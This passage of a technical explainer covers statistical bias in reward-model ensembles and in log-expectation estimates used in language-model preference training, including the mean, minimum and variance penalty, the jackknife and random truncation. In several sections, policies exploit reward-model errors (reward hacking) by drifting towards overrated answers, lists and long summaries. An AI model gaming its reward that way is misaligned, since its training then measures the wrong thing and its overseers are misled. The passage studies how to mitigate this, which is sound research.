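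The test could not distinguish between the ways of combining scores. On 120 test problems, selecting answers by the mean of the five scores yielded 12 correct answers. Using the minimum, a variance penalty or a weighting based on correlations yielded 13 each, and using the best single model, as judged on other problems, yielded 9. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so few problems had a correct answer to select.

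They also used 80 problems to try to calculate a guaranteed limit on the ensemble's error. The estimated variance was typically about 0.017, but the margin for sampling error was about 0.61, so the limit was too loose to be useful. Measuring the variance precisely enough would take about 100,000 pairs of answers.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine members' scores: their mean, their minimum, and their mean minus a multiple of their variance. The minimum and the variance penalty are pessimistic, because they give a lower reward when the members disagree. Hahami and colleagues derive all three from one expression, the pessimistic effective reward:

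−beta × log E[exp(−score / beta)],

where the expectation runs over the plausible scores for an answer. To obtain it, they imagine an adversary who may shift probability towards the lower scores but pays beta times the KL divergence for doing so. With Gaussian scores, the result is exactly mean − variance / (2 beta), the mirror image of the optimistic bonus.

Suppose four members score an answer 2 and the fifth scores it 0. The mean is 1.6 and the variance is 0.64.

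| Beta | Pessimistic effective reward | Mean − variance / (2 beta) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −1.60 |

The pessimistic reward approaches the mean as beta grows and the minimum as beta approaches zero. The variance penalty approximates it well when beta is large, but at a beta of 0.1 the approximation gives a reward far below the lowest score that any member gave.

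Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL penalty's beta here too, which would leave no extra setting to tune, though they note that the two betas can differ. In PPO experiments with a KL weight of 0.01, Coste and colleagues multiplied the variance by 0.1, while the formula would give 50. Their success with the variance penalty therefore doesn't support the number the formula gives.

The formula treats the members' scores as a sample of what the true reward might be. If the members are instead separate measurements with independent errors, averaging five of them removes four fifths of the error variance, so a penalty based on the full variance between members is about five times too large. If the members share most of their error, the same penalty is too small.

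Taking the minimum has another weakness, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. If one member scores every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others, the ranking by the mean stays the same, but that member may supply the minimum every time, so the ensemble acts like a single model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

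*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum over the implicit rewards of an ensemble of DPO policies. These rewards have the same problem, so the method first subtracts from each one the policy's average implicit reward over answers to the same prompt that were not in the policy's training data.

### Too little pessimism from small ensembles

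An ensemble usually has between three and ten members, so developers estimate the pessimistic reward from only a few scores. As with the soft value, the logarithm of an average over a few samples is too low on average. The pessimistic reward has a minus sign in front of the logarithm, so its estimate is too high on average and the method is less pessimistic than intended.

Suppose 80% of the reward models a developer might have trained would score a bad answer 2, and the other 20% would score it 0. At a beta of 0.1, the correct pessimistic reward is 0.16. But 33% of random five-model ensembles contain no model that gives the low score, and their estimate is 2. The average estimate across all possible ensembles is 0.74. At a beta of 1, the bias is smaller, with an average estimate of 1.31 against a correct value of 1.18.

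Taking the minimum also becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows. With independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, the minimum is on average 0.85 too low with three members, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten.

Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles. The penalty is linear in the estimated variance, so it has no Jensen gap if the variance estimate is unbiased. But with five members, that estimate has a relative standard error of 71%. Coste and colleagues divide by the number of members instead of one fewer, which makes their variance estimate 20% too low on average with five members.

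### The early experiments

The first results were discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned ensembles from one pretrained language model to judge summaries. When another model supplied the correct preference probabilities, the members' disagreement had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with the ensemble's error. Using disagreement to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they were fine-tuned from the same model.

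Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles nevertheless improve a policy. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and had it label answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels, sometimes after reversing 25% of the labels, and ran best-of-n with n as high as 12,500.

With 44-million-parameter reward models, all three ways of combining scores raised the final true reward above that of single models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on the reward scale's arbitrary zero point. With noisy labels, the true reward eventually declined as n grew under the mean, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty.

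In PPO without a KL penalty, using the members' minimum score or penalizing variance reduced the decline in true reward but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without a noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a weight of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final true reward. With noisy labels, disagreement among the members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean score, but only about 20% when it was trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had moved towards answers that some members overrated.

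The setup favoured ensembles in one respect. The same model produced the labels and later measured success, so the only errors in the labels were random flips, and there was no shared human bias for every member to learn.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences to test how much the source of an ensemble's diversity matters. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one. At each size, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs.

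When a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose by 2.21. The average rose by 1.96 when scored by models that shared its pretraining, and by only 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. Checking a model's choices against other fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model therefore understates the winner's curse, because the copies share some of the error.

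The next table shows how often the selected summary beat an unselected one, according to a larger reward model.

| Size of reward models | Single | Shared pretraining, mean | Different pretraining, mean | Different pretraining, minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

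The larger reward model was trained on the same human choices, so it may have shared the ensembles' errors. PaLM 2, a separate language model, also rated ensembles above single models. But its ratings showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made answers worse, which suggests that the larger reward model failed to detect some of the decline.

In reinforcement learning, ensembles helped more when the KL penalty was weaker, as the theory predicts. For 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on dialogue, a single model and an ensemble whose members had different pretraining both led to an evaluation score of 0.76 when the penalty's coefficient, beta, was 0.3. At a beta of 0.01, the single model led to a score of 2.25 and the ensemble to 2.65.

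Eisenstein and colleagues also identified five changes in behaviour that ensembles did not prevent. The share of dialogue answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human-labelled data. Training for summary quality made summaries twice as long and about doubled the amount of text copied from the source. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave these features high scores, even far outside the range in the training data, so disagreement between the models did not reveal the problem.

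### Cheaper ensembles and weight averaging

Running several large reward models takes a lot of memory. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) instead attached three output layers to one shared network and used the lowest of the three scores. In PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, this did about as well as three full reward models and clearly better than one. Since the output layers use the same features, they are likely to share errors in those features. Three full models fine-tuned from one starting point may also share many errors, which could explain why the extra networks added so little.

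*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) reduces computation further by averaging the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models, which leaves only one network to run. A small change to a network's parameters changes its score almost linearly, so for similar networks the averaged model's score is close to the average of their scores. The difference between the two is a Jensen gap, and its sign may vary from one answer to another because a neural network's score can curve either way. *WARM* reports that, on a summarisation task, a policy trained with the averaged model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time.

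Weight averaging requires reward models that share their pretraining, because parameters from separate pretraining runs do not correspond to one another. It therefore cannot use the more diverse ensembles of separately pretrained models that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues. It also produces only one score per answer, so disagreement between the models cannot be measured and penalised.

### When pessimism rejects the better answer

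Suppose five reward models all score an ordinary answer 2 and give an unusual answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If their errors average zero, the unusual answer's true reward is 3, and the mean correctly selects it. Taking the minimum selects the ordinary answer, as does subtracting more than 0.5 times the variance from the mean. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum can lower performance because it is so conservative. Yu and colleagues raise a similar objection to inference-time pessimism.

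Whether to use the mean or a pessimistic rule seems to depend on how much of the error is specific to each reward model. Pessimism helped most in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, which used very small reward models, noisy labels and strong selection. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, taking the minimum score worked slightly better than the mean at 220 million parameters and worse at the two larger sizes. Larger models may have less individual error to penalise, in which case taking the minimum mostly discards information. Neither rule corrects the members' shared bias toward lists or long summaries.

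*Pessimism's Paradox* reports that more conservative initial training with DPO, in which a large beta keeps the policy close to its reference, led to more reward hacking during later reinforcement learning. Its experiments used three reward models trained on different resamples of the data. The result challenges the assumption that a policy kept close to its reference is a safer starting point for further training.

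## General methods for removing the bias and their costs

Most of the Jensen gaps described so far arise because a program applies a curved function to an average of too few samples. Statisticians have several general remedies, and each requires more samples, increases the variance or does both.

We can compare the methods directly on the soft-value example from KL-regularised training, where the task is to estimate log E[W] from N independent samples of a positive quantity W. The reference policy solves a problem 10% of the time. With a beta of 0.5, W is 7.39 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the true mean, Z, is 1.64 and log Z is 0.494. The plain estimate is log m, where m is the mean of the N samples.

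### More samples, or subtracting the bias

If W has variance v, the plain estimate has

bias ≈ −v / (2N × Z²) and variance ≈ v / (N × Z²).

Doubling the number of samples, N, roughly halves both the bias and the variance. Going from 8 samples to 16 changes the bias from −0.080 to −0.042 and the variance from 0.156 to 0.084.

In language-model training, each sample is a generated answer that could have been used for something else. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, eight more answers per prompt from the policy being trained raised average accuracy by 1.25 percentage points, while eight more reference answers raised it by 0.71. Extra samples help only if they come from the right distribution. Cheng and colleagues turned off top-p truncation, a common setting that excludes the least likely tokens, because it can shift the estimate of log Z no matter how many answers are drawn.

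The second-order correction needs no extra samples. It estimates the bias from the scatter of the samples and subtracts it:

corrected estimate = log m + s² / (2N × m²),

where s² is the sample variance. With 16 samples, this shrinks the bias from −0.042 to −0.007 and raises the variance from 0.084 to 0.091.

### The jackknife

The jackknife estimates the bias by checking how the answer changes with one sample fewer. Let T be the estimate from all N samples, and let T′ be the average of the N estimates that each leave out one sample. Then

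jackknife estimate = N × T − (N − 1) × T′.

If the bias of T is c/N, the bias of T′ is c/(N − 1). Multiplying T by N and T′ by N − 1 makes both biases c, so the subtraction cancels them. A smaller bias remains, which shrinks as 1/N². In the example with 16 samples, this remaining bias is −0.002 and the variance is 0.092.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) uses the jackknife to sample from a sharpened version of a language model's distribution without training the model. Cutting the bias a hundredfold takes about a hundred times as many samples with the plain estimate and about ten times as many with the jackknife.

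Both corrections work badly when a few rare samples dominate the mean. At a beta of 0.2, a right answer has a weight of 148 and the true log Z is 2.76. If all eight attempts fail, the samples have identical weights, so both corrected estimates equal the plain estimate of 0. The jackknife gives 4.78 if one attempt succeeds but only 3.90 if two do, so the prompt with fewer successes gets the higher estimate. The jackknife's average bias is −0.19, compared with −0.93 for the plain estimate, but its variance is almost twice as large.

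Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, used the jackknife in preference training. They wanted a model to stay safe after other developers fine-tune it, so they maximised

−λ × log E[exp(−reward / λ)],

where the expectation runs over the policy's own answers. This penalises policies that sometimes give very bad answers. They estimated the expectation from groups of eight answers. Training curves looked the same with and without the jackknife, but after later fine-tuning, the model trained without it gave more harmful answers.

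That effect is surprisingly large. As with the pessimistic reward for ensembles, the objective is approximately the mean reward minus the variance divided by 2λ when rewards vary little compared with λ. Estimating the variance from a group of eight understates it by one eighth, so omitting the jackknife acts like raising λ from 0.2 to about 0.23. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that results depended little on the exact value of λ. Rewards may have varied more early in training, making the approximation less accurate, or the difference between the two models may be partly due to chance.

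### Exactly unbiased estimates

Repeatedly doubling the sample size gives a series that ends at the true value:

log Z = E[estimate from 8] + E[change from 8 to 16] + E[change from 16 to 32] + …

A program cannot calculate infinitely many terms, but it can pick one at random and divide it by the probability of picking it. On average, the result equals the whole sum. To estimate a change, the program draws the larger sample, takes the logarithm of its mean, and subtracts the average of the logarithms of its two halves' means.

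Each term needs twice as many samples as the one before, so its probability must be less than half the previous one to keep the average number of samples finite. The mean square of each change eventually falls to about a quarter of the previous one, so the probability must fall more slowly than that to keep the variance finite. Multiplying the probability by 0.35 each time satisfies both conditions. If W has such heavy tails that the mean square falls by less than half each time, no choice of probabilities keeps both the average number of samples and the variance finite.

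If the program always calculates the eight-sample estimate and a quarter of the time adds a random later term using new samples, it needs about 17 samples on average. The bias is exactly zero, but the variance is 0.246, nearly three times that of the plain estimate from 16 samples.

This is a randomised form of multilevel Monte Carlo. The ordinary form estimates a fixed number of terms, using many samples for terms that take little compute and few for those that take a lot, and has a small bias from the terms it omits. *Convex Optimization Is Free When Accuracy Is Expensive* (2026) cites the work of Blanchet and Glynn, who developed the randomised version for functions of expectations.

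Nobody seems to have reported using either form to remove a Jensen gap in preference training. *PS-PPO* (2026) uses random truncation in RLHF for a different purpose. It trains on each answer only up to a random cutoff and divides each token's contribution by the probability of including it, so a token included a quarter of the time gets four times the weight when it is included. This gives an unbiased estimate of a sum over tokens, which has no Jensen gap because it is linear.

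### When a small bias is preferable

Mean squared error combines the two kinds of error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Averaging independent estimates shrinks only the variance, so the best method depends on how much averaging follows.

| Method | Samples | Bias | Variance | Error of one estimate | Error of an average of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 8 | −0.080 | 0.156 | 0.162 | 0.0065 |
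| Plain | 16 | −0.042 | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.0018 |
| Second-order correction | 16 | −0.007 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.00014 |
| Jackknife | 16 | −0.002 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.00009 |
| Random truncation | about 17 | 0 | 0.246 | 0.246 | 0.00025 |

For a single estimate from 16 samples, correcting the bias makes the error slightly larger. When averaging five or more estimates, the jackknife is more accurate than the plain method. Random truncation becomes more accurate than the jackknife only after about 50,000 estimates. A gradient averaged over thousands of prompts is like the last column if the bias has the same direction on most of them. A target that a developer estimates once per prompt and then freezes is closer to the single estimate, because its error stays with that prompt throughout training.

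Some methods accept a bias for the sake of stability. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) adapts a model by adding a fixed amount to the score of each token in its vocabulary. It adds a small constant to an unbiased estimate, then calculates these amounts from the logarithm of the result. Without the constant, a token that never appeared in the samples would get a score of minus infinity. Like shrinkage, the constant pulls weakly supported values towards a common one.

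In *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the objective depends on a set of k answers, for example on whether at least one is right. Subtracting the average advantage within each set reduces the variance, but the gradient is then correct for sets of k − 1 answers instead of k. With k = 4 and a success rate of 10%, training would raise the chance of at least one success in three attempts (27%) instead of in four (34%). These objectives are similar enough that the lower variance may be worth the bias.

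### Independent halves for products and squares

Squares and products of expectations have a simpler remedy. If X₁ and X₂ are independent samples of X, then

E[X₁ × X₂] = E[X₁] × E[X₂] = (E[X])².

In the earlier example where X was 0 or 2, this method gives the correct value of 1 on average, instead of 2. It also removes the bias from the squared mismatch used to train value functions, if the data contain two independent next states for the same starting state.

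With N samples, one can estimate a squared mean without bias by multiplying the mean of one half by the mean of the other. Averaging the products of all pairs of different samples is also unbiased and makes fuller use of the data. This average equals m² − s²/N, where m is the sample mean and s² is the sample variance computed with N − 1 in the denominator.

Splitting the data into independent halves removes only part of the bias in a ratio. In *Correcting Stochastic Update Bias in Preconditioned Language Model Optimizers*, Nayak, White and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in AdamW, Sophia and Shampoo, three algorithms that compute parameter updates by dividing the gradient by an estimated quantity. Using the same examples to estimate the gradient and the divisor correlates their errors. Using separate groups of examples prevents this, but some bias remains because division is nonlinear.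 For example, if the divisor is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, its average is 1, but the average of its reciprocal is 1.33. Nayak and colleagues therefore combined separate groups with a second-order correction.

They trained a model with half a billion parameters from scratch and measured its loss on held-out text.

| Algorithm | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW | 4.836 | 4.687 |
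| Sophia | 6.665 | 6.595 |
| Shampoo | 5.792 | 5.681 |

These are single runs, and the corrected versions of AdamW and Shampoo also used higher learning rates, so the correction may not account for the whole improvement. For AdamW, splitting each batch in half made pretraining substantially worse, because the divisor became too noisy. The successful version split 512 examples into 64 groups and paired each group's gradient with a divisor calculated from the other 504 examples.

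In instruction tuning, which is closer to preference training, the best corrected runs lowered the loss by at most 0.001. With AdamW at its usual learning rate, separating the groups without correcting the division raised the loss from 1.347 to 1.351. Nayak and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model gives less noisy estimates, which leaves little bias to remove.

### Keeping the gap and optimising a bound

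Developers can also accept the average of the plain estimate as the objective. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, did this to train models on mathematical proofs and other answers that a program cannot easily check. The policy writes out its reasoning, and the training program calculates the probability W that the policy would then give a reference answer. The intended objective is log E[W], averaged over possible reasoning. Their method, JEPO, instead maximises

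E[log((W₁ + … + Wₙ) / n)],

with one W for each of n sampled pieces of reasoning. Jensen's inequality makes this a lower bound on log E[W]. Sampling gives an unbiased gradient of the bound, so the remaining question is how much the bound differs from the intended objective.

Suppose one policy's reasoning always gives the reference answer a probability of 0.5, while another's gives it 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. The intended objective is −0.69 for both. The table shows the bound for the second policy.

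| n | Bound |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.20 |
| 2 | −0.95 |
| 4 | −0.80 |
| 8 | −0.74 |

With n = 1, training strongly favours the consistent policy, and this preference fades as n grows. The bound never gets looser as n increases. The mean of n values equals the average of their n leave-one-out means, and the logarithm of that average is at least the average of the means' logarithms. Taking expectations shows that the bound for n is at least the bound for n − 1.

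Larger n also makes the gradient noisier, because the logarithm of the shared mean affects the update for every sample. Tang and colleagues reduce this noise with a leave-one-out baseline.

The first test of JEPO used MATH, where a program can check the answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and four samples per update, the four-sample bound clearly beat the single-sample bound at the same distance from the reference policy. It also matched ordinary reinforcement learning on test problems, although that method trained directly on the checker's results. Raising the number of samples in the bound from 1 to 8 improved the reward at a given distance from the reference policy. These results fit the theory but do not isolate the effect of a tighter bound, because JEPO also rescales and clips its advantages, so it does not follow the bound's exact gradient.

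On proofs, models trained with JEPO assigned a higher probability to reference solutions than models trained with supervised training did, at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues did not test whether the models' own proofs were correct.

Choosing a loss that is linear in the noisy quantity also avoids the gap, as the reward-model loss is linear in its labels. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trained image classifiers to predict probabilities estimated from random samples. It used cross-entropy, which is linear in its target, because the curved losses in earlier work bias the gradient.

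### Errors that resampling cannot remove

These corrections all reduce only the bias caused by noise that is redrawn with each sample, so they don't correct a reward model's fixed errors. Suppose that in the log E[W] example, the reward model wrongly gives full reward to another 10% of answers. The mean weight becomes 2.28 and its logarithm 0.82 instead of 0.494. More samples, the jackknife and random truncation would all give more accurate estimates of 0.82.

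Like the errors that an ensemble shares, this error can be corrected only with new information, such as expert labels or a reliable verifier. Retraining the reward model with some of the training comparisons left out (the jackknife) could reduce a bias caused by too few comparisons, but not one that the judges share.
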